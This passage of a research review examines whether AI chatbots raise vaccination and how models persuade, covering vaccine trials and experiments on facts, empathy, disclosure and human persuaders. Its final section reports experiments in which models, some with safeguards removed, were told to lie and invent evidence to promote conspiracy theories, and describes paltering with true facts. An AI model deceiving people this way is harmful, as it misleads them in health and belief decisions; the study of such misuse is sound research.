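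The researchers checked vaccinations against official records, but the area had no shared appointment system, so they relied on parents' reports of bookings in the final survey. Of the 117 parents counted as having booked or vaccinated, 99 were counted because they reported a booking. Parents who had received reminders from a coordinator might have described a vague plan as an appointment.

Counting bookings still made sense because many parents wanted the vaccine that protects against nine types of HPV, which was in short supply and often had a wait of six months or more. A two-week trial that counted only injections would have missed these parents. But some appointments fall through, and nobody knows how many of the 75 in the chatbot group ended in a vaccination. A later comparison would be hard to interpret because the control group got access to the chatbot after the trial.

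A fifth of parents were missing from each group, but this is unlikely to explain the result. Even if none of the 309 missing chatbot parents had booked or vaccinated, about 73 of the 324 missing control parents (23%) would have had to do so for the two groups to come out equal. Among control parents who stayed in the trial, 1.8% did.

### Changing minds or helping people act

Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both the chatbot and control groups, by about the same amount, which suggests that the chatbot did not win over many reluctant parents. The scoring even favoured the chatbot, because the researchers counted every parent who reported a booking or vaccination as "strongly willing". Among the remaining parents, about 69% of the chatbot group and 67% of the control group were willing at the end. Confidence in the vaccine rose a little more in the chatbot group, but the difference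 was not statistically significant.

The simplest explanation is that the chatbot mostly helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate. The chatbot group started with 961 such parents, about ten times the number who went on to book or vaccinate.

The questions parents asked only partly fit this explanation. Two public health experts sorted all 16,950 questions by topic. About 69% of users asked about age and eligibility, and many asked about cost, availability and booking, which are things a willing parent needs to know. But the most common topic was safety and side effects, which 89% of users raised. A mother may be willing in principle but put off booking until someone answers her question about side effects. If the chatbot's answer reassured her, it would have changed her mind about something that mattered, but she would have counted as willing both before and after. The measure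 also combined "willing" and "strongly willing", so it could not show whether parents moved from one to the other.

The chatbot may also have persuaded some reluctant parents and put off some willing ones, for example by telling them the price. These two changes could cancel out in the totals. Testing this would require knowing how many of the 92 parents who acted had been willing at the start, but the paper reports only group totals.

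Doctors and nurses may have done some of the persuading. Consultations with health professionals rose by 31.5 percentage points, about six times the rise in bookings and vaccinations. Parents also scored 0.70 points better than the control group on a ten-question test about HPV, so some may have gone to a clinic better informed. Hou and colleagues suspect that price and the vaccine shortage stopped many of these parents from booking or getting the vaccine. *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where some of the researchers work, likewise notes that cost, waiting times and uneven access often matter more than hesitancy.

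Willingness was originally one of the trial's two main outcomes. The researchers made it a secondary outcome after they got access to vaccination records and before formal recruitment began. That change was sensible, but the paper's abstract reports the gains in consultations and knowledge and omits that willingness did not rise. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the chatbot had overcome hesitancy.

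### Was it the conversation?

The researchers could match 1,051 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group to a record of a real conversation. Of these, 69 (6.6%) had booked or vaccinated. By subtraction, so had 23 of the other 243 (9.5%). At the control group's rate, only about four of those 243 would be expected to do so if they had never used the chatbot and nothing else had influenced them.

Some of the parents recorded as non-users probably did use the chatbot. Hou and colleagues note that matching could fail if a parent had entered the wrong details or another family member had used the chatbot. But if many were true non-users, something other than conversation contributed to the result. The reminders are an obvious candidate, because the control group didn't get any.

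Comparisons among users cannot show whether the chatbot led to more vaccinations. Parents who used it more than twice booked or got a vaccination more often than those who used it once or twice (9.2% versus 4.5%), but parents who are already planning a vaccination have more reason to come back. Users of the "nurse" persona did so about twice as often as those who used only the "expert", but parents chose the persona themselves, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The number of questions a parent asked was not clearly linked to booking or vaccination.

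The setting may also have helped, because class teachers recruited the parents, who may pay more attention to a link that comes through their child's school than to one from a stranger. About 85% of the parents the researchers identified joined the trial, which makes the sample more representative than a group of online volunteers. Parents in chatbot classes may also have talked to parents in control classes, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where schools give the vaccine for free. They also disclose that some of them belong to groups that have received research money from vaccine manufacturers, though the funders had no role in the study.

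### What help can do without argument

A much larger trial in Argentina separated the effect of a chatbot from that of a reminder. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) randomised 249,705 adults in the province of Chaco who were due another dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One third got no message, one third got a single WhatsApp reminder, and one third got a WhatsApp chatbot. Health ministry records showed who had received a dose within four weeks.

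In the group that received no message, 0.70% of people were vaccinated. The reminder raised this by 0.57 percentage points. The chatbot raised it by 1.56 points (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 1.77), or one extra vaccination for every 64 people. The reminder's effect was more than a third as large as the chatbot's. If reminders worked as well in the Chinese trial, conversation would not explain a substantial part of its result.

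The Argentine chatbot told people that they were due a dose, helped them find the nearest centre and asked them to pick a day. It then sent directions, and a reminder the evening before. Users replied by choosing from a menu, and the chatbot did not use a language model or argue for vaccination. The researchers left out people who had never had a COVID-19 vaccine because they wanted to make vaccination easier for people who were not strongly opposed to it. Only about 4% of those assigned to the chatbot completed every step, but the researchers estimated that each extra vaccination cost just US$46.

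Practical help can also work without a chatbot. A trial in 47 American clinics combined text messages before a visit, vaccine orders prepared in advance, and feedback to doctors on how they compared with colleagues (ContagionLive, 2026). Influenza vaccination during the visit rose by 5.1 percentage points, close to the 5.3 points in the Chinese trial. These were completed vaccinations, but the patients were already coming to the clinic.

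In a later trial, a chatbot programme greatly increased influenza vaccination but had no clear effect on COVID-19 vaccination. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025) offered South Asian adults in Hong Kong a scripted chatbot in English, Urdu and Nepali. For four weeks it sent them reminders and information, including how to book, and they could contact a research assistant. Three months later, 68.0% had received an influenza vaccine, compared with 2.0% of the control group. For COVID-19 vaccines, the figures were 2.3% and 0.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although intention to get that vaccine had risen relative to the control group right after the programme. By then COVID-19 seemed less urgent, and official guidance recommended another dose only for priority groups.

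The influenza result is hard to take at face value because the researchers randomised only six community centres, three to each group. Any other difference between the centres, such as a vaccination drive at one of them, could look like an effect of the chatbot. The confidence interval reflects this uncertainty. It puts people in the chatbot group at between 9 and 137 times as likely as those in the other group to have had the vaccine at three months.

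### Matching help to the person

In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a WhatsApp chatbot first asked people whether they planned to get vaccinated, because directions to a clinic are of little use to people who do not. The 374 participants lived in Hong Kong, were 65 or older and had never had the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia. The vaccine was free for them.

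In each of four monthly sessions, people who did not intend to get vaccinated saw a video in which a doctor explained the risks of the disease. Those who intended to but had no date in mind saw a video on safety in which vaccinated older people described mild side effects. Those who planned to go within a month got details of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place. The chatbot also answered questions by matching keywords to prepared answers. The control group's chatbot sent everyone a general video by the same doctor, and staff answered their questions later.

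A year after the last session, 29.4% of the tailored group had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of the control group. That is one extra vaccination for every nine people in the tailored group, with a confidence interval of five to 48 people. All 90 people who reported a vaccination sent a receipt. Some had probably changed their minds, since the number with no intention to get vaccinated fell from 117 to 84 in the tailored group and from 114 to 95 in the control group. But only 70 of the 187 people in the tailored group asked the chatbot a question, and the trial can't show whether the answers or the choice of video led to the extra vaccinations.

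The same research centre has also tested a language model that promoted influenza vaccination to older adults (Wang, Tsang and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*). The study was not a full randomised trial and had only 37 chatbot users, and Wang, Tsang and colleagues describe the evidence of effectiveness as preliminary.

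### Compared with a human helper

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates*, studied whether a chatbot can replace the staff who support people taking HIV tests at home. They offered free kits to 531 men in Hong Kong who have sex with men. Half could get instructions and counselling from a chatbot, and half from a trained person over a live chat or call.

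Within six months, 81.2% of the chatbot group and 85.7% of the other group had tested themselves. Before the trial, the researchers had agreed with health officials and HIV organisations that the chatbot would count as no worse if its testing rate was less than 10 percentage points lower. It narrowly met this standard, as the confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.8 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Among people who tested themselves, 91.2% of the chatbot group received counselling, compared with 62.6% of the other group. The chatbot was available at any hour, whereas the human counsellors worked by appointment. It also cost less, at about US$140 per person tested instead of US$157.

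Both groups got free kits and support, so the trial can't show how many men would have tested themselves anyway. The chatbot replaced a human service that already worked well. In an earlier trial of that service, 87.9% of men tested themselves, compared with 2.3% of men who had only seen general promotion of HIV testing.

Chatbots are sometimes less effective than human helpers. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a systematic review, describes a chatbot that encouraged adolescent men who have sex with men to take medicine that prevents HIV. Its users were less likely to make a clinic appointment or start the medicine than participants in programmes that worked through their peers.

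## What makes a model's arguments persuasive?

Models seem to persuade people mainly through facts and reasons. When researchers barred a model from using evidence, it lost most of its power to change beliefs. Making its replies shorter, making its tone less friendly or having it say openly that it was trying to persuade made no detectable difference. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories and politics. The results of health studies are mostly consistent with these findings, but those studies are worse at separating one cause from another.

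### Removing one ingredient at a time

A chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief supplies facts, writes at length, responds to that person's own reasons, stays polite and may seem neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied such features separately to find out which ones persuade people.

In the first of their two experiments, 1,290 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard conversation or a version with one change. The table gives the average fall in belief, with 95% confidence intervals.

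| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Inform only | The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | The model wrote about half as much | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Open aim | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
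| Debate | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |

Without facts, the model still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the September 11 victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Even the remaining 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate the model's effect, because people who give a high rating often give a slightly lower one when asked again. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

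The "no facts" instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. It could also have missed moderate effects of the other changes, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half the standard effect. Being open about the aim to persuade, for example, might reduce a chatbot's effect by a few points without the experiment detecting it. For each version except "no facts", Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half the standard effect.

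Facts also matter to persuasion on topics other than conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite experiments by Lin and colleagues around the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which chatbots acting as canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. It is less certain that facts matter as much for vaccination. Evidence can contradict the belief that the HPV vaccine often causes serious harm, but a common reason for waiting in the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues was to let the child decide when older, and facts about the vaccine can't settle who should decide.

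### More facts, or the right ones?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults who each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models instructed to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the simple instruction.

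Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation, and instructions that produce more claims may also change other things. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this more directly by limiting how much models could write and how fast. Normally the models replied almost instantly with about 294 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When their replies were limited to about 55 words and took a minute and a half to arrive, they made about 12 claims, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%.

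Shorter replies, by contrast, did not measurably reduce persuasion in *Just the Facts*. The interval for the concise version runs from 1.5 points less persuasive than the standard version to 6.9 points more. This is possibly because the concise model still made about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the standard version, and the last few claims may add little. Costello and colleagues favour another explanation, that a believer needs the particular fact that answers their own reason for believing, and a short reply can contain it.

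Hackenburg and colleagues found that models tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims, but could not establish why. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. The explanation matters to a health service because, if one relevant fact is enough, a chatbot can give a worried mother a short answer. But if the number of claims is itself persuasive, the chatbot could win her over with more claims than she can examine, which would hardly count as rational persuasion even if every claim were true.

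Models also seem to be less accurate when they make more factual claims. In the *Levers* experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all the combinations they tried.

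The errors look like a by-product of making many claims, since they didn't themselves persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors didn't put people off either. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

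The chatbots in the two HPV trials made few errors, perhaps because they dealt with one well-documented vaccine instead of hundreds of political issues.

### Fitting the argument to the person

A chatbot can tailor its arguments by responding to what someone writes during the conversation, or by using information it already has about them. Advance information added little in the *Levers* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. They also trained models on data that included age, gender and party affiliation. On average, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added a full point.

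Tailoring may still help despite those figures, because the models without advance information could also respond to what people wrote. In *Just the Facts*, every version of the conversation addressed the participant's own theory, so the study didn't test how well a generic rebuttal would work. But when participants whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them, they often mentioned facts and logic that addressed their particular claims.

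In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, both chatbots had information on each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, yet neither did better than official pages that were the same for everyone in a country. Perhaps the pages already covered the most common worries, so knowing a parent's particular worry gave the chatbots little advantage.

### Does empathy help?

Sehgal and colleagues also analysed the chatbots' messages in that trial. They used GPT-4o to list 23 persuasion strategies and a smaller model to rate how much each one featured in 449 conversations. Parents tended to finish with higher intentions to vaccinate when the chatbot had relied more on evidence, trusted experts and herd immunity (the protection everyone gets when enough people are vaccinated). Intentions tended to be lower after conversations with more active listening, personalised empathy and discussion of safety.

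This pattern doesn't show that empathy puts parents off, because parents' worries could explain both what the chatbot wrote and how willing they were afterwards. For example, a mother who has read a frightening story about side effects might still be unsure after the chatbot acknowledges her fear and spends most of the conversation on safety. Another mother might ask how the vaccine protects other people, hear about herd immunity and give a high rating. Sehgal and colleagues randomised which chatbot a parent used, but not which strategies it chose, and they warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect.

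Another problem is that the analysis combined the 23 strategies into six broader scales, one of which ran from evidence to personalised empathy. A conversation that moved towards evidence on that scale therefore automatically moved away from empathy. A separate rating of counselling techniques gave a different result, as parents tended to give higher scores when the chatbot had affirmed them.

*Just the Facts* provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomised the instructions. The model told only to inform did much less to build rapport and find common ground than the standard one, but it reduced belief about as much. This suggests that a chatbot doesn't need a warm manner to persuade people, at least about conspiracy theories. The experiment doesn't show whether warmth helps a frightened parent keep reading.

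Models tend to adopt a warm manner. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Human comments that had changed a poster's mind rarely expressed such trust. Crowdworkers judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of comparisons. But the posters had written before 2016 and never saw the models' replies, so the figure reflects the crowdworkers' impressions and doesn't show whether the replies would have worked.

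ChatGPT's ordinary answers about influenza vaccination also mix explanation with empathy. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 149 American students to discuss the vaccine with ChatGPT. All the conversations contained explanations. About 59% encouraged the student to check the information, for instance with a doctor, and 52% contained what the researchers coded as empathy. About 44% mentioned agreement among experts, and 39% cited official agencies. The researchers coded empathy generously, since one of their examples was a remark that mild symptoms after the injection are not uncommon.

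The students' misconceptions fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes to the vaccine improved from 5.84 to 6.18. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from the students thinking about the subject or wanting to please the researchers. Because every conversation contained explanations, the study also can't show what would have happened without them.

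### Conversation or a single message

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* compared a conversation with a single message, using a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 903 participants. Participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that addressed that theory. After allowing for the small fall in the control group, Costello and colleagues estimated that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

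Conversation had a clearer advantage in the *Levers* experiments. It was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. But the fixed messages were 200 words long, far less than a model usually writes over several replies. Some of the advantage may come from the extra information in a conversation.

In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in health. They recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer or weren't sure whether they had. One group read a short story about a cat and a dog. Another read a 642-word patient page from a medical journal. A third read a message of the same length that GPT-4.1 had written using details such as the person's age, education and politics. The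 fourth talked with GPT-4.1, which had the same details. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

Compared with the short story, the chatbot raised people's intention to do a stool test at home by 13.8 points out of 100, the AI message by 12.9 and the expert page by 7.5. Both AI versions did better than the expert page, but the trial can't show whether that was because of the personal details or the writing. All three also raised intentions to have a colonoscopy, but neither AI version raised them more than the expert page did. The HPV paper's summary of this trial, that the chatbot didn't affect colonoscopy intentions, is true only when the chatbot is compared with the expert page.

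The chatbot did not do significantly better than the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with it. This does not show that the two work equally well. In a later analysis, the researchers treated differences of up to 4.3 points in stool-test intention as unimportant. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 in favour of the chatbot, so an important advantage for the chatbot remained just possible. The researchers could not establish equivalence for colonoscopy either.

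The trial may also have underestimated what a good conversation can do. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change, but it mostly gave information and asked about practical details. It checked how people felt in 22% of its turns and explored their point of view in about 1%.

Clinicians in a health service can check a fixed message once before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot writes new replies for every patient. These scores don't capture that advantage. Sehgal and colleagues suggest preparing a library of messages for different groups of patients and validating them in advance.

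### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

Early research suggested that an AI label makes a message less convincing. *Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak et al., 2023) studied pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. According to Dönmez and Falenska's summary, people often found AI-written messages more persuasive than human ones, unless they were labeled as AI-generated.

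People may dislike a label and still be just as influenced by the message, and later studies that measured persuasion found little sign that disclosure makes messages much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, openly disclosing the aim to persuade had no clear effect. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew it was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the influenza study by Lu and colleagues, describing ChatGPT to students as more or less credible made no difference.

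In a smaller study, *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) had ChatGPT rewrite six vaccine messages, mostly public tweets, to make them more interesting. The 138 respondents had no significant overall preference for either version. They often chose whichever message came first, which makes the results for individual messages hard to interpret. They learned only after choosing that ChatGPT had written half of the messages. Most then said that this would improve their opinion of a message, but the study didn't test whether it did.

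Trust in AI has some influence on how persuasive a model is. Costello and colleagues pooled data from 2,594 people in three experiments and found that the chatbot reduced conspiracy belief by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. But it still reduced belief by almost 11 points among people whose trust was well below average.

Averages like these can hide people who reject the chatbot outright. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, describe participants in an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs who thought the chatbot was gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." More facts from the same source might not persuade that person at all. Wardle and colleagues recommend asking participants beforehand what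 they think a chatbot is and whose interests it serves, which most trials don't do.

If disclosure does little to make a chatbot less persuasive, health departments have no good reason to hide that it is an AI or that it favours vaccination. A label would then also give parents little protection against a chatbot that misleads them.

### Models against people

In the experiments on human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had people and models argue for the same ten UK policies in text conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further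 the models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | Models' lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

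During the coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness didn't clearly improve. They matched only the slowed-down models, which had to write as briefly as people do. The rules may have widened the gap between people and AI, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, as a clinic's staff easily could.

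The models' advantage also held for a small decision about real money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking with the model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

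For that experiment, the researchers told the model to explain what a donation would achieve, not just to supply as many facts as possible. They had previously found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. The same could be true of vaccination. A parent who has heard the facts about HPV may still need to know which clinic is open on Saturday.

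None of this shows that a chatbot would persuade a parent better than the family's own doctor. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants and could only type. Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI's advantage might disappear when the persuader has an existing relationship with the person, as when doctors write to their patients.

### What newer models might change

Most of the vaccine trials used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers have since released much more capable models, but greater capability doesn't always make a model more persuasive.

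In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion. The training developers do afterwards could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size, and it was also more persuasive than the larger GPT-4.5.

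Training for persuasion can help small models catch up with larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It improved the leading companies' models by only about 0.6 points.

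A current model might therefore be more persuasive than a leaflet that GPT-4o could only match, but we can't tell from the existing trials whether it would be. Conspiracy belief fell more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4, for example, but the two experiments also recruited and selected participants differently. A current model could also write a better leaflet, which would be harder for the chatbot to beat.

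Some of the limits in the vaccine trials, such as price and shortages, don't depend on the model. The effects of newer models also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a second donation decision, about four and a half months after the first, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a clear effect.

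Accuracy has to be checked again for each model, even when a new version keeps the same name. Sehgal and colleagues had a clinician check HPV chatbots that ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the political experiments, the share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version.

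## Can models persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones?

In conversations about conspiracy theories, a model allowed to lie raised people's belief when arguing for the theories about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the increase by about two-thirds but did little to weaken its arguments against the theories. The participants were undecided, and most of the theories were not about medicine. No published experiment appears to have had a model argue against vaccination and then measured people's willingness to vaccinate.

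### The same theory from both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. As in *Just the Facts*, participants described a conspiracy theory, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked with a model and rated it again. But these participants chose theories they were unsure about, and the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against them. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

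The researchers chose undecided people to make the comparison fair. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of one theory, so if believers had moved down further than sceptics moved up, the researchers could not have told whether the arguments or the differences between the groups were responsible. Undecided people also have room to move in both directions.

One participant gave a rating of 49 to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and backed it with invented evidence, and the rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, the model corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10. Most participants' ratings changed much less. The table gives the average change in points, with 95% confidence intervals, for the first three experiments, and the share of the model's checkable claims that were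 false.

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed (1,092 people) | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate (818 people) | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% | 4.0% |

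In the first two experiments, the system prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. In both, the rise and fall in belief did not differ significantly in size, and the confidence intervals rule out a gap of more than about 4 points. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made little difference. With them, the model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as without them.

The study had no control group that skipped the conversation or talked about something else, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups. But participants could easily tell which way the model was arguing, and some may have shifted their rating to be agreeable, which would make both effects look larger than they were.

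True claims should be more persuasive than false ones, because people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. But a model that is allowed to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that beliefs change mainly because of the evidence presented. A participant who has just read a dozen specific claims has no quick way to check them, so invented evidence can apparently persuade as long as it looks real.

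A minority of the claims were false, even when the model was free to lie. When it argued for a theory, standard GPT-4o made about 13 checkable claims per conversation, and about three of them were false. The version without safeguards also made false claims when it argued against the theories, and did so at more than twice the standard model's rate. A health department therefore can't assume that a model's claims will be accurate just because it is arguing for the truth.

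Participants' impressions of the model did not protect them from being misled. In both experiments, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it had argued for the theory, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it less adversarial and no more biased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after they talked with a model that promoted the theory, and by 0.37 after they talked with one that argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so one model was agreeing with them and the other was telling them they were wrong. For the same reason, a mother who is already uneasy about a vaccine might find a chatbot more pleasant if it agrees with her.

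### Why the accuracy instruction worked

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, even when promoting a false theory. Its arguments for the theories then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which is not significantly different from the falls in the other two experiments. The share of false claims dropped to about 6%, so the model could evidently tell many of its false claims from true ones and leave them out when told to.

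An earlier version of the paper, which covers only these three experiments, explains further how the instruction reduced the effect. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which lowered the average.

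The model's arguments were also weaker when it did promote the theory. From the figures in the earlier version, belief must have risen by about 8 points in those conversations, compared with about 12 for the same model without the instruction. On this rough calculation, weaker arguments and changes of side each explain about half of the reduction. (The earlier version also puts the loss of effectiveness among the conversations that went as instructed at 67%, but a loss that large would not fit its own average.)

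The remaining effect probably came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model that can't invent evidence can still choose suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, and mention two real events together so that one seems to have caused the other. The reply in the first section about HPV infections that usually clear up is an example.

The most accurate quarter of conversations in each experiment supports this explanation. In those conversations, belief in the theories still rose by 13.4 points without safeguards, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 with the accuracy instruction. However, the researchers did not assign accuracy at random. Some theories contain more truth than others, and people may have been more open to those theories anyway.

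It could be easier to mislead people with true statements about vaccines than about many conspiracy theories. A model arguing against the HPV vaccine can cite its price and its real side effects, while one arguing that the moon landing was faked has few useful facts to cite. Instructing a model to be accurate might therefore protect parents less than it protected these participants, but nobody has tested this.

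The instruction also works only if someone chooses to include it, and a campaigner writing a system prompt to put parents off vaccination would leave it out. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It would protect people from deliberate misuse only if developers built the same constraint into the model.

### Newer models

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested more recent models with their standard safeguards, again with permission to lie. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them and mostly argued against them.

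GPT-5.2 argued people out of their theories in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*. Its refusals therefore show that a developer can make a model that argues well against false theories and won't argue for them. They are also a clear change from the same company's GPT-4o, which went along with nearly every request.

One model's refusal to promote a false theory protects only the people who use that model, because someone who wants to spread the theory can choose another. Three of the four models in this experiment would have worked for that purpose. A refusal to promote well-known conspiracy theories also doesn't show how a model would respond to a subtler request, such as one for an accurate but one-sided list of a vaccine's drawbacks. Tests of refusals on health disinformation address part of that question and belong with the evidence on safeguards.

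### Large changes, corrections and posts

In the first experiment, the average shifts were similar, but large shifts were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. Of these people, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Smaller shifts were more common among people who heard arguments for the theory. Many of them came to think it might have some merit, while a smaller number of those who heard arguments against their theory gave it up almost completely. Costello and colleagues see this as a possible sign that truth has an advantage when people change their minds in a lasting way.

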